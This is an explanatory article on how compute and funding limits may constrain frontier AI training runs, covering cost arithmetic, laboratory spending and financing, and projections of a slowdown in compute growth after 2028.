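# Compute and funding limits on frontier AI training, and what they mean for AI timelines

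## What a training run is, who pays for it, and what it means for a constraint to bind

A training run is the process that produces one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, train them on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an article from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Anyone who extends the recent pace of AI progress into the future is also assuming that this spending will keep growing. If money, chips or electricity run short, the dates they forecast may be too early.

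### Training compute and the stages of a run

Researchers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training one model. They count in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is a single operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication, and they give the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Four quantities determine the total:

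training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × duration in seconds

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips in a large run fall well short of their peak, partly because they wait for data from one another. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% of peak for most training work. At 30%, 100,000 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

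The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of a training run. In pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. When the network makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, so that later predictions improve. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts the base model to its uses. It combines further training on selected examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics or coding problem, and the algorithm rewards successful attempts.

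Developers expect more compute to produce more capable models mainly because it has done so before. A network with more weights can represent more patterns, and more examples allow the algorithm to set those weights better. Both require more operations. Bengio and colleagues attribute most of the capability gains of the past decade to larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of its GPT models except GPT-5.

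That exception is part of a wider shift. Bengio and colleagues found that since the start of 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model work through more intermediate steps before it answers. Both use compute, and the reasoning models that rely on them need more of it during training and each time they answer a question. Developers have therefore changed where they use compute, but they still depend on it as much as before. Bengio and colleagues call the continued investment a bet, and they consider both a plateau by 2030 and an acceleration plausible.

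### Three uses for the same chips

A laboratory, meaning a company or division that develops frontier models, spends most of its compute on work other than the training runs that produce its named models. Some of this is experimental compute, which it uses to try out ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, rehearse large runs, and train models that it never releases. It also uses compute for inference, which means running a trained model for customers or its own staff.

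The best-documented split of compute spending is OpenAI's for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs, and another $1.8 billion on inference. Final runs were roughly 7% of the total, experiments and other research 66%, and inference 26%. The totals come from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread part of the research cost over several years.

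Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed comparable figures when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu combined those figures with estimates for the models each company had released, and found that final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. The sample is only three companies, and the error margins are wide. The figures also measure dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of FLOP is probably somewhat lower than their share of spending. Even so, all three companies put most of their research compute spending into something other than final runs, although their research spending differs more than thirtyfold.

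These uses compete because they largely run on the same hardware. A laboratory that has rented a given number of chips for a year has a fixed number of chip-hours, so any hours it uses to serve customers are unavailable for research. But inference brings in revenue that helps pay for research, and research produces the models that customers pay for. The split between them can change quickly. OpenAI used most of its compute for research and development in 2024 and divided it about equally between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

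The split matters for any forecast of a slowdown. If final runs take a tenth of the research budget, a laboratory can double its spending on them by cutting its other research by about a ninth. A laboratory that reaches a limit on its total compute may therefore keep training larger models for a time by running fewer experiments, which would slow improvement in its methods.

### Who pays

Epoch AI's estimates for five leading laboratories at the end of 2025 appear below. They are in H100-equivalents, which express chips of different makes as the number of H100s with the same computing power.

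| Laboratory | Compute in use, December 2025 (90% interval) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Microsoft and other cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Amazon, Google and other cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Meta, its parent |
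| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | SpaceX, its parent |

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rent nearly all their hardware and have had no large profits to pay for it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors), a newsletter piece that draws on press reports of OpenAI's accounts, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion that year and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026 and returned to a loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (The Tribune, 2026).

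Outside investors cover the gap. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on the stock market, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It raised another $26 billion privately from a group that included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Several of those investors also supply Anthropic.

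Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, pay for AI with income from their other businesses. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta earn their money mainly from advertising, Microsoft from software and cloud services, and Amazon from retail and cloud services. They buy chips and build data centres, keep part of the capacity for their own models and products, and in most cases rent out the rest. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even these companies have limited funds. In May 2026 Epoch AI noted that capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, already took up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the expansion.

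The same few companies can fund an AI developer, supply it, and compete with it. Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion by late October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). Both, along with Microsoft, also rent computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude to their cloud customers, and offer competing models.

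Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that rent out AI chips and fund themselves largely by borrowing. Banks and investment firms finance neoclouds and, increasingly, the laboratories. Some lend to a special purpose vehicle, a company created for a single transaction, which buys chips and leases them to a laboratory. In one deal for Anthropic, called Big Sky, the vehicle raised $35 billion, and Broadcom backstopped most of it, promising to cover part of the lenders' losses if payments stopped.

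### When a constraint binds

A constraint binds when relaxing it would speed up progress now, while relaxing the others would not. Suppose a laboratory has $1 billion, renting a chip costs $20,000 a year, and cloud companies have 200,000 chips free. The laboratory can rent only 50,000 of them for a year. Another $200 million would let it rent 10,000 more, while another 100,000 idle chips at the same price would change nothing, so money is the binding constraint.

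Now give the laboratory $6 billion and leave only 100,000 chips for rent. It spends $2 billion, and the remaining $4 billion gets it nothing until someone makes more chips. Chips bind. In both cases

chips rented = the smaller of (budget ÷ price) and (chips available)

and the binding constraint is whichever term is smaller.

A laboratory with spare money can bid for chips that others are using and may get them, but the world's stock stays the same. Money can therefore limit each laboratory while chips limit all of them together. This matters now because the leading laboratories have been growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that,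 they could grow little faster than the total, however much money they had.

Constraints also differ in severity. It is hard to stop growth in compute completely. Even if spending on chips stayed flat, each year's purchases would add to the stock of working chips, and newer chips would be faster for the same price. Most plausible limits would slow growth rather than stop it, so that a laboratory whose compute had been quadrupling each year might see it double instead. Others make growth more expensive but barely slow it, at least for a while.

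Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is a case of the last kind. The company usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), but demand for Claude had outgrown what it had booked, so it took $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Anthropic gave this as the main reason for its operating loss, although it would have made an operating profit without $2 billion in non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. The Tribune reported that the company told investors it had consistently operated where "customer demand exceeds available compute". The shortage raised Anthropic's costs but did not stop it from growing, as revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion.

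A high enough price limits quantity, because each dollar rents fewer chips. Over a few months, the supply of chips and data centres is nearly fixed, and extra money mostly changes who gets them. Over five years, money can pay for new factories and power stations if someone commits it early enough. Committing early is dangerous for a company without large profits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said early in 2026 that buying for tenfold annual growth and getting fivefold growth would bankrupt the company. A laboratory may therefore run short of chips in 2027 because it could not risk ordering them in 2025, and whether chips or money held it back is partly a matter of definition.

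### The question in two parts

Will compute or funding limit frontier training for several years, rather than just a quarter or two? If so, how much would that delay transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution? Even a tight limit on compute would cause little delay if better methods made up for it, or if transformative AI arrived before the limit took hold.

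Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that frontier compute cannot keep growing at its current pace unless the world economy changes fundamentally and soon, but that even a slowdown around 2029 would be no reason to expect progress to stall. People who stress the limits conclude that if transformative AI has not arrived by the time compute growth slows, it could take many years longer than current trends suggest. Their opponents reply that revenue from more useful models will pay for further growth and that better methods will make up for most of any shortfall, so any delay will be short.

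## What a $30 billion training run is, counted three ways

A "$30 billion training run" can mean three different amounts of money. It may be the purchase price of the chips, networking, buildings and power supply that the run uses. It may be the amortised cost, which is the share of that price that a single run uses up. Or it may be everything a company spends in a year on compute for experiments and training. The purchase price of a system is often ten to twenty times the amortised cost of a run on it, so confusing the two leads to large errors in estimating how much further spending can grow.

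### The formulas

The purchase price depends on the number of chips and on everything each chip needs around it:

purchase price = number of chips × price per chip, including its share of servers, networking, buildings and power supply

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay by Vladimir Nesov (2025) on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a system of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips costs $4 billion to $5 billion. A breakdown in the comments puts the cost per chip at about $34,000 for servers, about $10,000 for networking, and about $5,000 for land, buildings, cooling and power equipment.

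A system remains useful after a run ends, so its owner charges only part of the price to that run:

amortised cost = purchase price × (length of run ÷ working life of the system) + energy

For OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their chips, the closest equivalent is chip-hours multiplied by the hourly rent. Renting 100,000 H100s for 100 days at $2 an hour each costs $480 million. If the same system cost $4.5 billion to buy and lasted four years, 100 days would account for about $310 million of that price. Rent is higher because it also covers electricity, staff, interest, idle periods and the owner's profit.

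The research bill covers a period instead of a run:

research bill = chip-hours used for experiments and training in a year × average cost per chip-hour

### The Abilene example

OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, comes close to a "$30 billion training run" in the first sense. The data-centre developer Crusoe is building it as part of OpenAI's Stargate programme, and Nesov expected it to hold 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026. Each chip has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A rack of 72 costs about $4 million, including its share of the building and other equipment, which makes the site's purchase price $22 billion to $28 billion.

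To find the training compute, Nesov assumed 40% utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips achieve) and a run of 3.5 months, or about 9.2 million seconds:

440,000 chips × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP per second

1.1 × 10²¹ × 0.4 × 9.2 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is about 200 times his estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022.

Nesov made this forecast in 2025, so his numbers describe a plan rather than what Crusoe built. Fewer chips or lower utilisation would reduce the total in proportion. At 25% utilisation, the middle of the range that Denain and Wu use for pretraining on a slightly weaker version of the H100, the same run would yield about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The planned system would be as fast as about 1.1 million H100s, nearly two thirds of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using for all purposes when the year began.

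Nesov did not work out an amortised cost. The arithmetic below does so for the upper end of his price range, with an assumed working life of four years:

$28 billion × (3.5 months ÷ 48 months) ≈ $2 billion

Electricity would add only about $150 million over 3.5 months if each chip, including its share of the cooling and networking, drew 2 kilowatts and power cost $60 per megawatt-hour. So a training system that costs nearly $30 billion supports a run that costs a little over $2 billion.

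A run with an amortised cost of $30 billion would need a far larger system. On the same assumptions, and leaving out energy:

$30 billion × (48 ÷ 3.5) ≈ $410 billion for a run of 3.5 months

$30 billion × (48 ÷ 9) = $160 billion for a run of nine months

Nesov considered even a $140 billion system in 2028 only borderline plausible. At Abilene's prices and utilisation, both of these runs would perform about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the cheaper system runs fewer chips for longer. Amortised cost therefore rises with training compute, while the purchase price depends on how fast the developer wants the result. A developer short of capital can buy a smaller system and wait, but it will fall behind its competitors if the run takes too long.

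The cost of the run also depends on the Abilene system's assumed working life. It would be $2.7 billion if better chips made the system obsolete after three years, and $1.4 billion if the system remained useful for six.

### What individual runs have cost

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of past costs. It covers 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, between October 2015 and the end of 2023. For each model, it estimates the chip-hours of the final run and the price of the chips, then adds the cost of the rest of the server, the network and the electricity. Google does not sell its own AI chips (TPUs), so the study estimates their cost from manufacturing expenses and the prices of comparable chips.

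Cottier and colleagues did not assume a fixed working life. Chips lose value mainly because better ones appear, so the team tied depreciation to price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Price-performance had been improving by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 38%. At that rate a chip is worth 72% of its original price after one year. The cost of a run is the value that the chips lose while it lasts:

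amortised hardware cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. Under this method, each year of use costs about 32% of the hardware's value, compared with 25% if that value is spread evenly over four years. For a 3.5-month run on a new $28 billion system at Abilene, the cost is $2.6 billion instead of $2 billion.

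The team found that the amortised cost of frontier runs, including energy, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 was the most expensive at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the amortised cost of the run. When the team used cloud rental prices instead, individual runs cost about twice as much on average, but growth was almost the same, at 2.5-fold a year, so the trend is more reliable than the cost of any single model. The growth rate does depend somewhat on TPU prices, which are uncertain. Without the models trained on TPUs, it was about threefold a year.

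Putting GPT-4 beside two of the systems that Nesov described shows how far apart purchase price and amortised cost remain as systems grow.

| Training system | Purchase price | Amortised cost of one run | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022 | $0.8 billion | $0.04 billion | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100,000 H100s, 2024 | $4–5 billion | $0.3–0.4 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Abilene, forecast for 2026 | $22–28 billion | $1.6–2.0 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

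The costs for GPT-4 come from Cottier and colleagues and exclude buildings. The amortised costs of the two later systems are based on a 3.5-month run and a four-year life, and exclude energy.

Cottier and colleagues also examined the full cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. This cost includes experiments and the pay of researchers and engineers. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total, staff 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. Much of the staff cost was company shares, and without them the staff portion fell to between a fifth and a third. Because energy is such a small part of the total, even doubling electricity prices would make a run only slightly more expensive. A power shortage can still delay the construction of a data centre.

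GPT-4.5 is the best-documented large training run after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated its cost from the size of the cluster and the length of the run, because it had better evidence for these than for the training compute. It assumed a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and used ranges for the number of chips and days. The middle values of these ranges imply a cost of $400 million to $500 million, and the extremes imply $130 million to $1.2 billion.

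The second *International AI Safety Report* gives a similar figure, about $500 million for the largest current runs, and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next ones. On the older trend of 2.4-fold growth a year, the cost of a run would have risen from $40 million for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about $550 million by March 2026. Cottier and colleagues projected $1 billion by the start of 2027. A run on all of Abilene in 2026 would be well above that trend.

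A company's best-known model may cost much less than its largest training run. Dario Amodei said in 2024 that companies would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. But he put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of its time, at "a few $10M's", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*.

### The yearly research bill

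Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 research bill at $5 billion, with $3 billion for training compute and $2 billion for research compute. It assumed that OpenAI was spreading the research compute cost over two years. Epoch AI added the two figures because OpenAI had not explained how it distinguished training from research. OpenAI's projected bill for 2025 was about $9 billion, according to Epoch AI.

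Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If research takes half, as it did in 2025, OpenAI will spend about $25 billion on research compute. That would already put it close to $30 billion by this measure, although nobody has reported its actual split for 2026.

The figures for 2025 are at least consistent with one another. A third of $50 billion is about $17 billion, and half of that is close to the projected $9 billion for research. The accounts that capefearadvisors describes show payments to Microsoft of close to $17 billion, which is similar to the whole compute budget, although the payments may include charges for things other than compute.

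Anthropic has published more in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimated that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, compared with $1.20 billion a year earlier. Research alone cost somewhat less, but Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and does not disclose the split between these uses.

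The filing can also be used to check Epoch AI's estimate, based on press reports, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or $6.8 billion in total. The company reported spending $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Epoch's estimate was only about 7% too low, which gives some reason to trust the similar estimate for OpenAI in 2024. However, the filing does not confirm the split between training and inference.

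Anthropic paid $9.9 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the previous two quarters combined, The Tribune reported. The total for the first nine months was $18.8 billion, over half of the company's operating expenses, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). If two thirds of the third-quarter amount went to research and internal use, as in the first half, that spending ran at about $26 billion a year. The true rate was probably lower, because the company took on its short-term capacity that quarter to meet customer demand.

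### How much of the bill goes to final runs

Final training runs accounted for between 10% and 23% of research spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's share was the highest, but it depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. Denain and Wu estimate that training its video model, Hailuo 02, cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. That is about 40% of the company's spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the company's total still includes the research behind those models.

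Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs, because they can copy methods the leaders have already tested and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits this explanation but Z.ai does not, and the question remains open. It affects how to interpret a cost estimate, because a competitor that already knew which methods worked might reproduce a model for little more than the cost of its final run, while the company that invented the methods also had to pay for the experiments.

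Cottier and colleagues assumed much less experimentation. They multiplied the compute of the final run by 1.2 to 4 to cover the development of a model, which raised GPT-4's hardware cost from $40 million to $90 million. The ratio at OpenAI in 2024 was about ten, but OpenAI's bill also includes basic research and work on unreleased models. Cottier and colleagues also drew on older evidence, mainly from the development of GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, an openly released model of 2022. Their split between hardware and staff may therefore understate compute's share of a laboratory's costs today.

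The shares also give a rough idea of what final runs cost in 2026. If Anthropic spent 10% to 23% of its $5.93 billion on final runs, that was $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion in the first half of the year, spread over all its models. If OpenAI's research bill is $25 billion for the whole year and a tenth goes to final runs, that would be $2.5 billion, enough for one run on the full Abilene system and little else. Both estimates assume the proportions of 2024 and 2025 still hold, and Anthropic's is probably too high because the $5.93 billion includes its internal use of Claude. They suggest that the largest runs of 2026 cost between several hundred million dollars and about $2 billion, far below $30 billion.

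### Whether one run is still a sensible unit

All these estimates assume that a run has a clear beginning and end, which was reasonable when pretraining used nearly all the compute. Denain and Wu count pretraining and post-training together as the final run, and where a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they count the base only once. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series of 2024 and early 2025, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as the base model. At the lower end, how this training is counted hardly affects the total, but it has a large effect as reinforcement learning grows.

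One difficulty is that a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs more than a FLOP of pretraining. Much of the work consists of generating attempts at tasks, and generating text uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu convert compute into dollars with this formula:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining on H100-class chips costs about $225 million. At 10% utilisation, the same number of operations costs about $560 million. The right utilisation figure for reinforcement learning is unclear. Denain and Wu give 5% to 20% in their article but 1% to 10% in its appendix. If OpenAI used all of Abilene for reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, 3.5 months would still cost about $2 billion but yield only 10²⁷ FLOP, a quarter of the total for pretraining.

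The boundary between a run and the research around it is also partly a convention. Suppose a model writes a million solutions to mathematics problems and the developer trains on the best of them. If this happens during reinforcement learning, the compute used to write them counts toward the final run. If an earlier model wrote the solutions beforehand, Denain and Wu would count that compute as synthetic data generation, and so as research. A developer can also build several products on one pretrained model, or release a version and continue training it. In either case, there is no single correct way to divide the cost of the shared base among the products.

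The size of a single training run can be a misleading guide to how much compute a company uses. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, so someone looking only at the largest runs would think the company had cut back. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected research spending had nearly doubled. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned how to scale up post-training.

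A single run remains a useful unit for pretraining. Its chips must exchange updates constantly, so they need fast connections and must all be available at once. A developer cannot use spare hours on many small systems instead of one large one. Reinforcement learning is more flexible because separate groups of chips can generate attempts and send back the results. As more compute goes to it, the research bill becomes a better guide than the cost of a single run to how much computing power a laboratory is putting into improving its models. The purchase price matters more for financing, because someone must commit the money before the first run begins, and the later runs and customers meant to pay back most of it may not materialise.

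## How fast spending has grown, and what happens to compute when it stops

A developer can build a faster training system by spending more on it or by getting more computing speed for each dollar:

speed of the system = purchase price × price-performance

The growth rates multiply in the same way, so if spending doubles in a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much speed, the next system is 2.8 times as fast. Better chips have kept price-performance rising for decades. Spending on a single system cannot grow at its recent rate for nearly as long, because it would soon exceed any company's income.

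### How much of the growth came from money

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* compares the peak speeds of three training systems. In 2022, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, with a combined peak speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A system of 100,000 H100s reached 10²⁰ in 2024, and Nesov expected the Abilene system to reach 1.1 × 10²¹ in 2026. That is an increase of about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

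Nesov then separated the growth in price-performance from the growth in spending. An H100 cost about $45,000, including its share of the building and other equipment, and performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A Blackwell chip cost about $55,000 and was 2.5 times as fast, so each 10¹⁵ FLOP per second cost $22,000. Price-performance therefore doubled in two years, or grew 1.42-fold a year, close to the long-run rate of 1.39 that he took from Epoch AI. Over the same two years, the purchase price of a leading system rose from $4–5 billion to $22–28 billion, or about 2.35-fold a year.

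Annual growth of 2.35-fold in spending and 1.42-fold in price-performance gives 3.3-fold growth in speed, a little short of 3.55-fold. The figures differ because Nesov measured costs from 2024 but speed from 2022, and systems grew slightly faster in the first two years. Cottier and colleagues' estimate of $800 million for GPT-4's hardware provides a starting cost for 2022. From there to the middle of the range for Abilene, spending grew about 31-fold in four years, or 2.36-fold a year, which leaves 1.5-fold a year for price-performance. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about two thirds of the growth in speed. The true share is probably a little lower because the GPT-4 figure leaves out buildings.

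If spending kept growing 2.35-fold a year, a leading system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The 2028 system would perform about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP per second, enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Nesov thought the 2030 system probably could not be built unless AI had crossed enough capability thresholds by then. That system would cost more than three quarters of what the world is spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

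Other estimates of spending growth are similar or lower. Epoch AI found that the dollar value of the compute available to OpenAI had been growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued and construction times did not lengthen, it would lead to a trillion-dollar system around 2030. A broader Epoch AI study of 500 AI supercomputers, reported in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, found that performance had doubled every nine months and that a single site could cost as much as $200 billion within a few years. Its data go back to 2019, before the AI investment boom.

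### If spending levels off

The slowdown that Nesov described happens only if AI has not earned enough by about 2029 to pay for the next, larger system. If it has, spending can keep rising and the arithmetic below does not apply.

Suppose a company builds the $140 billion system in 2028 and spends the same amount, after inflation, on each of its successors. Growth then falls from 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold, the pace of price-performance alone. Between 2022 and 2028, training systems would have become about 2,000 times as fast. The time needed to do that again is

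ln(2,000) ÷ ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years

so an increase that took six years the first time would not be complete until about 2050.

Growth in a laboratory's total compute would slow more gradually than growth in its largest system, because the laboratory keeps using its older chips. For example, a laboratory might buy 3.3 times as much computing speed each year as the year before, then freeze its spending. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year and the laboratory retires every chip after four years, its total compute still doubles in the first year after the freeze. It then grows 1.7-fold in the second year, 1.5-fold in the third, and 1.4-fold a year from the fourth onwards. The older chips give the laboratory the equivalent of a little under two extra years of growth at 1.4-fold a year. These chips are more useful for experiments and inference than for pretraining.

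Spending could also fall. Nesov expected a slowdown around 2029 or 2030 to leave many AI companies bankrupt or irrelevant, and investment to recover later from a lower base. If the budget for a leading system halved to $70 billion, improvements in price-performance would take about two years to make up for the lost compute.

Epoch AI uses similar arithmetic for the whole industry to warn that frontier compute cannot keep growing at its current pace without a change in the world economy. Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI compute, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if total capex more than doubles every year, even as chips get cheaper. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, capex would pass $4 trillion in 2029, or roughly 4% of today's world output.

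Nesov did not particularly expect the plateau. In his scenario, reinforcement learning also fails to scale and nobody makes another transformative advance before 2045. He wrote the essay because he could not confidently rule that out.

### Testing the replies

One commenter on the essay preferred to start from the supply of chips. Training compute then depends on the chip area factories produce, the speed of each square millimetre, and the share of all chips used in one run. The commenter expected these to grow 1.65-fold, 1.35-fold and 1.5-fold a year for the three years after 2025, which together give about 3.3-fold, close to Nesov's rate. After a slowdown, the share used in one run would stop rising, while the chip area produced would grow 1.3-fold a year and speed per square millimetre 1.2-fold. Compute would then grow 1.56-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years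 instead of 22.6.

Nesov doubted that world chip production determines what one company can afford, but he arrived at nearly the same growth rate from the history of large investments. The biggest telecommunications projects of the dot-com boom, around 2000, cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could each spend about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. He supposed that the leading AI companies of 2050 would likewise have annual budgets three times the cost of the largest project of the late 2020s, and that a training system could take up two years of that budget. A leading system would then cost $840 billion, six times the $140 billion of 2028. This brings the date forward by about five years, to 2045, and implies that spending grows by roughly 10% a year.

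Another reply concerned Nvidia's profit margins. If competition forced chip prices down, the same budget would buy more compute. Nesov calculated an upper limit by assuming that 90% of the price of an H100 server was margin, so that removing it would cut the cost of a whole system by about 60%. This would be a one-time gain equal to 2.8 years of growth at 1.4-fold a year. The real gain is likely to be smaller. According to a later comment, Nvidia's margin is about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, and removing it would equal only ten months of growth. Google already avoids much of this margin because it designs its own chips. If prices fall before 2029, the gain will also come while compute is still growing fast, making the later slowdown sharper.

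A harder objection is that price-performance may depend on spending. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so if sales stop growing, chips may improve more slowly. Nesov replied that the price-performance trend had continued through many earlier changes in what drove it, and that research paid for by the current boom would take years to show up in chips. Neither side had data to settle this. The effect would be large, because if price-performance improved only 1.2-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 42 years.

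Price-performance has recently improved faster than Nesov assumed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, reports that it has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, in constant 2025 dollars. But price-performance was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips, so the average covers little more than one change of chip generation. It also comes from a period of record spending, when the objection about research budgets would not yet apply.

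| Assumption after 2028 | Growth in system speed | Time for the next 2,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Flat spending, chips improve at Nesov's rate | 1.40-fold a year | 22.6 years |
| Flat spending, chips improve at Epoch AI's rate since 2023 | 1.49-fold a year | 19 years |
| Spending grows 10% a year, chips improve at Nesov's rate | 1.54-fold a year | 18 years |
| Chip production grows 1.3-fold, chip efficiency 1.2-fold | 1.56-fold a year | 17 years |
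| Flat spending, chips improve at half the usual speed or so | 1.20-fold a year | 42 years |

Adding all the favourable adjustments together would count some gains twice. One commenter's forecast of 1.4-fold growth a year through 2045 combines 1.25-fold from more performance per unit of chip area with about 1.1-fold from cheaper chip area. The latter figure already includes a one-time fourfold gain from shrinking margins at Nvidia. Without that gain, the forecast falls to about 1.3-fold a year and the 2,000-fold increase takes 28 years. The replies therefore shorten the slow period by several years at best, and none comes near restoring the pace of 2022–2028.

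### Why training compute has grown faster than the systems

Epoch AI's best-known trend is steeper than Nesov's. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. This figure is for growth in the total operations used to train released models, while Nesov's 3.55 is for growth in the speed of the systems available to train them.

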